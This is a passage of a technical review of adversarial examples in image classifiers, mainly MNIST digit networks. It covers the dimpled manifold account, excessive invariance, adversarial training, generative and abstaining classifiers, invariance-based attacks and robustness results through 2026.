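One of Tanay and Griffin's experiments suggests why a weight penalty might fail in a deep network. They rescaled the pixels so that each varied equally across the digits, then trained a support vector machine with the penalty that gave the best accuracy. Its test error was only 1.2%, but the tilt was 95% of a right angle. Rescaling had magnified pixels at the edge of the image that almost never contain ink, so even small weights on those rescaled pixels were equivalent to large weights on the original ones. Deep networks also apply their penalties to weights on rescaled and recombined pixels, so the penalties may be equally ineffective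 at keeping the boundary away from the digits.

### Boundaries that cling to the digits

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) bases its account of deep networks on the observation that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. For MNIST, Shamir et al. approximated this surface with an autoencoder that compresses each digit to 16 numbers.

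They describe training as having two phases. The boundary starts in a random position, and each misclassified image pulls it towards the surface that contains the images. After a few passes through the data, it runs close to that surface almost everywhere. In the second phase, training makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes just below the images of one class and just above those of the other. Since the boundary is now close to every image, a small step at right angles to the surface is enough to cross it. The network's scores change sharply across the surface, which lets training separate the classes with shallow dimples but also makes the network easy to fool.

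Shamir and colleagues plotted the boundary in two- and three-dimensional examples, where it did cling to the data and then dimple. While training a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, they measured how far test images were from the boundary. The average distance fell quickly at first and then fluctuated without falling further, as the account predicts. However, the distance was already small before training, so clinging can't fully explain why it is small.

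On MNIST, restricting the search for a perturbation to directions along the surface increased the average change needed to fool the network to 3.68, about 3.6 times its length without the restriction. Restricting the search to directions off the surface increased the length by only 3%. Changes along the surface also made visual sense. Those that turned a 7 into a 9 added a loop at the top, and those that turned a 7 into a 1 shortened the horizontal stroke. The network's boundary along the surface therefore seems to lie roughly where a person's reading would also begin to change, though no panel of readers checked this.

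The claim that perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the surface is weaker than it sounds, because almost any direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. Shamir and colleagues divided each perturbation's length by the length of its part along the surface, so a higher ratio means a more nearly perpendicular direction. They compared this ratio with the one expected for a random direction.

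| Images | Ratio for random directions | Ratio for perturbations | Effect of the part along the surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% |

The MNIST perturbations move away from the surface at a shallower angle than random noise would, and only the CIFAR-10 perturbations move away at a steeper one. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST may be an exception because even a linear classifier does well on it.

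The last column gives the share of the change in the margin that comes from the part of the perturbation along the surface. This column adds little information beyond the ratios. If a network is nearly linear over such a short distance and the perturbation follows the gradient, each part's effect is proportional to the square of its length, so the ratios alone predict shares of about 7%, 3% and 3%.

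The approximation of the surface is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 2.1 between an MNIST digit and its rebuilt version, about twice the distance from a digit to the decision boundary. But the mean squared error they report implies a distance of only 0.15, so one of the two figures must be wrong or on a different scale.

Shamir and colleagues' account offers another reading of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network trained on perturbed and seemingly mislabelled photographs learned to classify ordinary ones. With two classes, each perturbation moves an image across the boundary to the other side of the surface. The second network's boundary first clings to these shifted images, then dimples to fit their new labels. The dimples bring it back roughly to where the first network's boundary was, so the second network classifies many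 of the original photographs correctly. Shamir and colleagues say this needn't contradict the explanation by non-robust features, which they identify with directions off the surface. They leave open why perturbations transfer between networks.

Training on altered images could help decide between the accounts. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on constructed perturbations removes the tilt. Shamir and colleagues think it mainly deepens the dimples and leaves the boundary's overall course much the same. They expect random noise during training to deepen the dimples too, since most of it also points away from the surface. But when Sutton and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 training images, even large amounts did little to make the networks harder to fool, and accuracy fell sharply.

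### Images that only the network calls a 3

The network's region for 3 is too small close to ordinary digits but far too large elsewhere, and it extends into parts of pixel space where people see no digits at all. Nguyen and colleagues showed this in 2014 by evolving images. They began with random pixels, kept the images to which a network gave the highest score for some digit, changed them at random, and repeated the process. The results included static that the network labelled as digits with high confidence but that people could not read as any digit.

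A network can also give the same answer to two images that people read as different digits. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built a network that makes such pairs easy to construct. It turns the 784 pixel values of a digit into 784 other numbers without losing any information, so it can run backwards. Ten of these numbers are the logits, and the classifier ignores the other 774.

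To make a pair, Jacobsen and colleagues combine the ten logits from one image, say a 3, with the remaining 774 numbers from another, say a 7, and run the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the same logits as the 3 but generally looks like the 7. They found that they could combine almost any visible content with any set of logits, on both ImageNet and MNIST. The experiment holds only the logits fixed, although their abstract says that the hidden activations stay unchanged.

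Many images share the same logits, as expected, because ten numbers are too few to identify every point in a space of 784 dimensions. Surprisingly, these images differ in ways that change which digit people read. A gradient search also found image pairs with nearly equal logits in an ordinary ResNet-152, so the effect isn't limited to reversible networks.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all the evidence available. They tested this by adding one pixel to the left border of each MNIST training image, whose position indicated the digit. Networks learned to classify these images without errors. When the researchers removed the extra pixel from the test images, a ResNet misclassified 73.8% of them and the reversible network 57.1%, although the digits were intact.

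The reversible network was then trained with an extra penalty whenever a second classifier could predict the digit from the ignored numbers. Its error without the pixel fell to 34.7%. On ordinary MNIST digits, changing the ignored numbers now altered a digit's style but not its identity. This is good evidence that the original loss contributes to the problem, although 34.7% is still a very high error rate on clear digits.

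The same image can show both kinds of mismatch. Suppose people read an image as a 3 and the network outputs 5. Compared with a nearby 3, the image shows excessive sensitivity, because the network's label has changed and people's reading has not. It shows excessive invariance when compared with a 5 that has the same logits, because people now read a different digit but the network still outputs 5. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore treat the two as views of the same errors from different starting images.

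In 2023, Feather and colleagues applied a related idea to many image and sound networks. They started from noise and adjusted it until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a natural image or recording. The result, called a model metamer, produces the same activations as the original from that layer onwards. People often couldn't recognise metamers matched at a late layer. Other networks often couldn't either, so a network's insensitivity to changes in its input is partly specific to that network. Many adversarial examples, by contrast, fool several networks.

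### Confining a digit to a bounded region

A softmax classifier can assign a high probability of 3 to an image whose activations are far from those of any training digit, and an evolutionary algorithm can find such images. LeNet-5's original output layer, from 1998, instead measures the distance between the last hidden layer's 84 activations and a target for each digit.

LeCun and colleagues drew each target as a stylised picture of its digit on a 7 by 12 grid, with each cell set to 1 or −1. If an input is accepted as a digit only when the squared distance between its activations and that digit's target is below a limit, the accepted activations form a ball around the target. They expected most untypical inputs to fall outside these balls.

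One of their training criteria also includes a "rubbish" class with a constant penalty. As an invented example with only three digits, suppose the squared distances from the activations to the targets for 3, 5 and 8 are 1, 4 and 6, and the constant is 5. Raising e to minus each value and dividing by the total gives a probability of 93% for the digit 3 and 2% for rubbish. If the activations then move away from all three targets, adding 6 to each squared distance, the probability for the digit 3 falls to 12% and rubbish rises to 87%. Without a rubbish class, the softmax probabilities would not change.

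Using distances matters less when the network chooses between two digits. Subtracting one squared distance from another cancels the squares of the activations, so the boundary between 3 and 5 is flat in the space of the 84 numbers, as it is with softmax. A perturbation can still push a 3 across that boundary while keeping it in the region where the network accepts digits. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a radial basis function network, which also scores images by closeness, and it still misread more than half of the perturbed digits.

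The region is also bounded only in the space of the last hidden layer. The earlier layers can map very different images to nearly the same 84 numbers, so the corresponding region in pixel space may still contain static or images of other digits. A limit on the distance can also make the network miss a legible 3 in an unusual style by rejecting it. In a bank's cheque reader, where LeNet-5 was used, rejecting such a digit and passing it to a person is safer than reading it as a 5.

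## Training a network to miss fewer digits, and checking the result

No single fix prevents every kind of miss. The easiest fixes change the training images or the network's first filters, and the harder ones change how the network learns or what it computes. Each fixed network needs its own tests, because some fixes only hide misses and others create new ones.

### More varied training digits

The first thing to try is data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Distorted copies cut LeNet-5's test error from 0.95% to 0.8%. Nobody has to label the copies, since each one keeps the label of its original.

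Training on altered copies mostly helps a network read digits altered in the same ways, and training on shifted and mirrored copies lowered LeNet-5's accuracy on negatives. The obvious fix is to train on negatives too. In Bergman's experiment, a tiny network trained on both ordinary digits and negatives became about equally accurate on each, but it lost some accuracy on ordinary digits. A larger network would probably lose less.

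### Filters for both directions of contrast

A designer can also build the tolerance into the network, so that it doesn't need to train on negatives. Babaiee, Hasani and colleagues (2021) did this in *On-Off Center-Surround Receptive Fields for Accurate and Robust Image Classification*, using two kinds of fixed filter modelled on cells in the retina. An on-centre filter has positive weights in the middle and negative weights around them, so it responds to a bright spot on a darker background. Its weights come from subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one, scaled so that the positive weights add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. An off-centre filter has the same weights with their signs reversed.

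Taking the negative of an image changes a filter's output from w·x to (sum of w) − w·x. These weights add up to 0, so the new output is −w·x, which is what the off-centre filter gives on the original image, and the two filters swap outputs.

For example, a 3-by-3 on-centre filter might have a weight of 1 in the middle and −1/8 on each of the eight neighbours. On an inked pixel with two inked neighbours, its output is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. In the negative, the middle pixel is blank and six neighbours are inked, so its output is 0 − 6/8 = −0.75, and the off-centre filter gives 0.75.

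Babaiee and colleagues split the network's early layers into two pathways, added the on-centre output to one and the off-centre output to the other, and rejoined the pathways later in the network. They trained the network only on ordinary digits. The accuracies below are averages over six runs.

| Network | Ordinary digits | Inverted digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard convolutional network | 99.1% | 29.0% |
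| With on-centre filters only, in an earlier design | 99.2% | 35.7% |
| With on- and off-centre filters | 99.1% | 93.9% |

The repair removes most of the misses on negatives without lowering accuracy on ordinary digits. Accuracy on negatives probably stays below 99.1% because the swap is incomplete. Each pathway has its own trained weights, and the trained filters beside the fixed ones still respond differently to a negative.

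The fixed filters also raised accuracy on photographs of objects with strong random noise, from 26.5% without them to 70.4% with both kinds. But there is no reason to expect them to help with a rotated digit, whose contrast is normal.

### Training on the worst nearby image

Nobody can list every small change that might fool a network, but a computer can search for the worst one. Adversarial training repeats this search for every training image throughout training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as a minimum of a maximum:

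minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over r in S of loss(θ, x + r, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its label and r for a perturbation. S is the set of allowed perturbations. For MNIST, each pixel can change by up to 0.3. The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation for each image, and the outer minimization is ordinary training on the resulting images.

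One round of training on a batch of digits goes as follows.

1. Add a random perturbation to each digit, changing no pixel by more than 0.3.
2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel, and move every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now more than 0.3 from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1, move it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has taken 40 steps.
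5. Adjust the weights once to lower the loss on the altered digits, keeping their original labels.

The search in steps 2 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD). It applies the fast gradient sign method in many small steps, computing a new gradient at each one. It adds 40 passes through the network to every adjustment of the weights, so training takes roughly 41 times as much computation as usual.

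Step 5 treats the perturbation as fixed, even though changing the weights changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the search has found the true maximum. The network is not entirely smooth, because ReLUs and max pooling have kinks, and the search only approximates the maximum. In practice, the loss on the altered images still fell steadily.

The method also depends on the search finding perturbations close to the worst possible. To check this, Mądry and colleagues took a few images and started the search from 100,000 random points around each. The searches ended at different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist somewhere the gradient doesn't lead.

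The table gives the trained network's accuracy on test digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.3.

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Unchanged digits | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps from one starting point | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps from 20 starting points | 89.3% |
| The same, with perturbations made for a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

After ordinary training, the same network got 99.2% of the unchanged digits right, but only 6.4% of digits changed by a single step of the fast gradient sign method. Adversarial training therefore made the network miss about 40 more of the 10,000 unchanged test digits, but removed most of the misses that small changes cause.

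The network has to be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small one this way, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, it gave the same digit for every image, although ordinary training made it accurate. The search for perturbations also has to be thorough. When the limit on perturbation size was large, networks trained with the fast gradient sign method learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations it produces but had no resistance to PGD.

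MNIST may be unusually easy to protect against this kind of change. If every pixel were either blank (0) or full ink (1), a change of up to 0.3 would leave blank pixels at 0.3 or below and inked ones at 0.7 or above. Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would then restore the original digit. Photographs have no gap like this between light and dark, and adversarial training helped much less with them. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255 (about 0.03), Mądry and colleagues' network correctly classified 87.3% of unchanged photographs and 45.8% of perturbed ones.

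### Classifiers that model each digit

The networks described so far learn only what separates one digit from another. A generative classifier learns a model of what images of each digit look like, and outputs the digit whose model can best reproduce the image it is given.

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott and colleagues, 2018) introduced a digit classifier called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It has ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each contains a decoder that turns a short list of numbers into a picture of its digit. To classify an image, ABS searches for the numbers that make each decoder reproduce the image most closely. The score for a digit depends on how close the match is and on how typical those numbers are. An adjustment makes the ten probabilities nearly equal when no decoder can reproduce the image, so that random noise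 doesn't get a confident label.

A simplified version of the classifier shows why small changes to an image should have little effect. Suppose it compares only the L2 distances from the image to the closest picture each decoder can draw. Say the distance is 3 for the decoder that draws 3s and 7 for the one that draws 5s. A perturbation of length d can raise the first distance by at most d and lower the second by at most d, so the label can't change from 3 to 5 until d reaches (7 − 3) ÷ 2 = 2. A network trained only to separate the digits has no such guarantee, because its logits can change steeply over a short distance.

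Schott and colleagues report that the smallest changes that fool ABS are large and make sense to people. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), ABS resists changes to a limited number of pixels, and changes with a limited L2 norm, better than adversarial training does, but it does very poorly when the limit is on how much each pixel can change. A variant called Binary ABS restores resistance to this last kind of change by first rounding each pixel to black or white, but it works only on greyscale images.

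ABS was hard to extend to photographs. A preliminary version classified only 54% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the amount of computation grows with the number of classes, since each class needs its own model and its own search for every image.

Later generative classifiers use diffusion networks, which learn to remove noise from images. The classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest prediction error. Jaini and colleagues reported in 2023 that such a classifier, built from an image generator, classified by shape in 99% of cases where shape and texture conflicted. In the same year, Chen and colleagues reported about 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs perturbed by up to 8 levels. Both methods are slow because the network has to run many times for each label.

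### Declining to answer

A network can also avoid mislabeling an image by declining to label it. In *SafetyNet*, Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017) hypothesized that adversarial examples produce unusual combinations of active units in a network's late layers. Their system records whether each of these units (ReLUs) is above or below a threshold. A second classifier compares the resulting code with codes from natural and adversarial images, and rejects the image if its code looks adversarial. They tested the system on photographs, not digits.

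They also rejected CIFAR-10 photographs when the second-highest probability was more than a quarter of the highest. This rule rejected 7% of unaltered photographs and 44% to 63% of those that attackers had altered to get past the detector.

In *WisdomNet*, Tran and Aygun (2020) use a network's mistakes to teach it when to abstain. They train an ordinary network, collect the training images it still gets wrong, and relabel them "reject". Then they add a "reject" output and continue training on those images alone. This changes the whole network, which also begins to reject some images it used to classify correctly.

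They tested a convolutional network on 1,991 images of 4s and 9s.

| Network | Correct | Wrong | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1,980 | 11 | 0 |
| After | 1,907 | 0 | 84 |

The network no longer gives wrong labels, but it now fails to read 84 digits instead of 11, including at least 73 it had read correctly before. Any of the 84 that people can read are still false negatives. As with the bank's cheque reader, this trade-off makes sense when a person can look at the rejected digits.

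Even with zero errors among 1,907 accepted digits, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.2%. Tran and Aygun leave open when to stop the second round of training, and if it continues too long, the network will reject everything. Choosing the stopping point by looking at the test digits would make the result too favourable. The method also rejects more images when there are more classes. With the digits 0 to 4 and a separate "reject" output for each, it rejected 9.8% of the images, and with all ten digits the share was "much higher".

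### Attacks adapted to the repair

If an attack causes fewer misses after a network is retrained, the network may have improved, or the attack may be failing to find the misses that remain. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell from 95.6% under a one-step attack to 89.3% under a 100-step attack with 20 starting points. The one-step attack alone found fewer than half of the misses that the stronger attack found. Other researchers' attacks lowered accuracy only slightly further. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) reports 88.79% for MNIST and 44.71% for CIFAR-10.

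ABS is harder to test because its answer comes from a search, which prevents an attacker from computing gradients in the usual way. Schott and colleagues therefore included attacks that don't need those gradients, and found that without these attacks, ABS would have looked more robust to L2 changes than it is.

To beat a system that can abstain, an attacker needs a single image that fools the classifier and gets past the detector. Such attacks by Lu and colleagues succeeded less often against SafetyNet than against an earlier detector. However, they say SafetyNet relies partly on hiding its gradients. It records each unit as above or below a threshold, which removes the slope an attacker would follow.

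Hiding a network's gradients has turned out to be a weak defence. Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can often replace the step that hides the gradient with a smooth approximation and use the approximation's gradient instead. They broke most of the recent defences they examined. SafetyNet's results therefore show that the attacks of 2017 mostly failed, but not that few undetected misses exist.

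### Changes that the training left out

A network can also resist the changes it was trained on but few others. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) compared several MNIST classifiers built to resist such changes, testing them on more than one kind. The table gives the share of digits that kept their original label under attack.

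| Classifier | Any 25 pixels changed | All pixels changed by up to 0.3 | All pixels changed by up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 0% | 92% | 7% |
| ABS | 43% | 8% | 0% |
| Binary ABS | 63% | 77% | 60% |

The adversarially trained network does very well at the limit it was trained with, but it loses nearly all of its resistance at 0.4. It has none when the attacker can change 25 pixels by any amount. This casts doubt on Mądry and colleagues' finding that their network, trained with a per-pixel limit, stayed quite accurate under changes with an L2 norm of 4.5. Changing 25 pixels gives an L2 norm of at most 5, so their gradient-based attack may have missed the worst changes of that size.

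Larger changes need the same check. Someone who repairs a network with on- and off-centre filters should test it on rotated and blurred digits as well as negatives, and someone who adds rotated copies to the training data should test the network on negatives.

### Altering the digit until people read another

All the tests above count the original label as the right answer. But changing every pixel by 0.4 can turn one digit into another. For example, a faint grey stroke can turn a 3 into an 8. A network that still outputs 3 passes the test even though the digit is now an 8.

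Tramèr and colleagues call an image an invariance-based adversarial example when it has been changed so that people read it differently but the network's answer stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues found that ordinary networks also don't respond to some changes that matter to people, but Tramèr and colleagues looked specifically for changes within the limits used to train robust networks. Their methods include an algorithm that changes few pixels.

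1. Take a test digit, say an 8, and all the training digits with other labels.
2. Make altered copies of those training digits, rotating them by up to 20 degrees, shifting them by up to six pixels, shearing them by up to 20% and resizing them by up to 50%.
3. Find the copy closest to the 8, which might be a 3.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than 0.5, and group these pixels into clusters.
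5. Apply different combinations of the clusters to the 8. A generative network scores how much each result looks like a real digit, and the best one is the candidate.

The last two steps halve the number of changed pixels on average. When the limit is on how much each pixel can change, the algorithm instead blends the test digit with a close example of another digit as far as the limit allows. The search doesn't use a classifier, so the same set of images can be used to test any network.

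The algorithm ran on 100 test digits, and one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified 100 images each, and half of the images were unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of readers agreed on a new digit. The readers classified the unaltered digits almost perfectly, with all of them agreeing on 98 of 100 and more than 90% agreeing on each of the other two.

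| Alteration | Successful by algorithm | Successful by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 25 pixels changed | 55% | not reported |
| All pixels by up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| All pixels by up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

For the first row, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new reading, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement. These add up to 107, so at least one count must be wrong.

They then showed the algorithm's successful images to the classifiers. The next table gives the share of these images on which each classifier agreed with people's new reading.

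| Classifier | About 25 pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 limit 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The ordinary network had an error rate of 49% on the images altered by up to 0.4, compared with 84% for the network with adversarial training and 92% for Binary ABS. All the classifiers agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits. Much of Binary ABS's error probably comes from rounding pixels, which erases a stroke of 0.4 that people can see plainly.

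These percentages come from few images. Those for 0.3 are consistent with a set of 21 digits, in which 33% would be 7 of 21, with an exact 95% interval of about 15% to 57%. The pattern is more convincing than any single figure, because every robust classifier did worse than the ordinary one in all three columns. Agreement with people also fell as the limit used in adversarial training grew, and even a limit of 0.1 left a network worse than the ordinary one.

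The ordinary network does well here because it changes its answer easily, but it does so even when the right answer hasn't changed. It kept none of its original labels under the attacks in the previous table. A repaired network has to pass both tests, changing its answer when the right answer changes and keeping it otherwise.

Some networks come with a mathematical proof that they resist limited changes to an image. One by Zhang and colleagues is proven to label 87% of the test digits correctly even when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, provided the original labels remain right. Across all 100 images that the algorithm altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. It agreed with people on 12% of the 50 images altered by hand. These results don't contradict the proof, which guarantees only that the network's label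 won't change, even if the alteration makes people see a different digit.

### Why one limit cannot fit every digit

Tramèr and colleagues argue that this conflict follows from using a simple distance. They call a distance aligned with people's reading if, for any image, every image of the same digit is closer than every image of a different digit. None of the usual norms comes close to meeting this condition. One of their examples turns a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, a change with an L2 norm of at most √20, or about 4.5. Moving a vertical stroke sideways by one pixel has a larger norm, 6.3, even though it leaves the digit the same.

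Suppose a network gives the same answer for every image within an L2 distance of 5 from that 3. It then misclassifies the new 5 as a 3. Reducing the distance to 4 removes this error, but the image with the moved stroke now falls outside that distance, and the network may misclassify it. In general, let e be the size of the smallest change that turns an image into another digit. A network whose answer stays constant beyond e misclassifies the new digit, but if the answer stays constant only up to e, larger changes that leave the digit the same can still cause errors.

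The argument assumes that the distance isn't aligned. A network that is constant beyond e must then make an error, while one that is constant only up to e may make one but doesn't have to. A perfect classifier would make neither kind of error, so the trade-off comes from the training goal and doesn't limit what a network could learn. Switching to an aligned distance doesn't make the problem easier, since Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

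A second argument explains how an over-robust network can score well on ordinary test digits. They analyse artificial data with two classes, +1 and −1, under these assumptions:

- One feature equals half the class, so it is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign alone determines the correct answer.
- A second feature is +1 or −1. It has almost nothing to do with the class in general, but cleaning up the dataset has made it match the class nearly always.
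- Many other features each carry a faint trace of the class, which the cleaning has also strengthened.
- A small share of the labels are wrong.

A classifier that uses only the second feature is right on, say, 95% of this dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can reverse its answer. But changing the first feature by just over 0.5 reverses the correct answer, and the classifier ignores that change. A classifier trained purely for accuracy has the opposite problem, because tiny changes to the many faint features can make it give the wrong answer.

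MNIST has features like the second one. The number of pixels darker than mid-grey should have little to do with whether an image is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect it. Training on altered images can break such accidental links. When Tramèr and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often on the altered digits, but they still did worse than the ordinary network when the limits were large.

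### Images on which classifiers disagree

A test can also use images on which two classifiers disagree, so nobody has to choose a kind of change or a limit. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, constructed images that one classifier labels as one digit and a second labels as another. At least one classifier must be wrong about each image, and people's readings show which.

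Golan and colleagues gave each digit its own probability between 0 and 1, so a classifier could detect two digits or none. For classifiers A and B and the digits 3 and 7, an image's score is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 3, one minus A's probability for 7, B's probability for 7, and one minus B's probability for 3. If A gives 0.9 for 3 and 0.05 for 7, while B gives 0.8 for 7 and 0.1 for 3, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is 0.8. The search starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. They accepted images that reached 0.75.

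Golan and colleagues compared nine MNIST classifiers, including ordinary convolutional networks, two networks with adversarial training, and ABS. Thirty people saw 720 of the constructed images, 20 for each pair of classifiers, along with 100 ordinary test digits. For each image, they rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The researchers then measured how well each classifier's probabilities correlated with these ratings.

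ABS predicted people's ratings best, followed by a simple generative model that compares pixels directly, a network that classifies images by how well it can redraw them, and the network with adversarial training under an L2 limit. When two ordinary networks labeled an image differently, people usually couldn't read it. When ABS and an ordinary network labeled an image differently, people could nearly always read it, and they read the digit that ABS gave, which makes the image a false negative for the ordinary network.

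Several controls suggest that the improvement came from modelling the digits. Ten separate ordinary networks, one per digit, did no better than a single one, so having one model per digit isn't enough. Adding non-digit images to an ordinary network's training set didn't stop it from classifying meaningless pictures as digits. ABS also kept its advantage when the search started from real digits.

But ABS was worse than the ordinary networks at predicting people's ratings of ordinary test digits. Most of the images in the experiment were unlike anything a person writes, so a different mixture of images could have changed the classifiers' ranking. The average of other people's ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any classifier did.

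On CIFAR-10, a network trained both to classify photographs and to model them was the best predictor overall. On the constructed images alone, it was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks.

### Robustness by 2026

On MNIST, adversarial training reaches about 90% accuracy against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel. Raising that figure may not be a good goal, because hand-made changes within the same limit changed which digit people saw 88% of the time.

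The limits on changes to photographs are about a tenth as large as those for digits, and progress on photographs has depended heavily on scale. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger networks and a great deal of generated training data had raised accuracy on perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs to about 74%, from about 45% in 2018. Accuracy on unaltered photographs is close to 100%. They extrapolated that more scale would raise accuracy on perturbed photographs slowly until it levelled off near 90%. From a small test, they estimated that people's accuracy would level off at about the same point, because some of the perturbed photographs no longer match their labels.

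For ImageNet, researchers usually limit changes to each pixel to 4 brightness levels out of 255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. In 2024, Wang and colleagues reported about 71% accuracy under attack for a very large network trained adversarially on a collection of about a billion web images. The previous best was about 60%.

Ordinary training has not produced this resistance by itself. In 2026, Stevinson and colleagues could still fool vision transformers with small perturbations.
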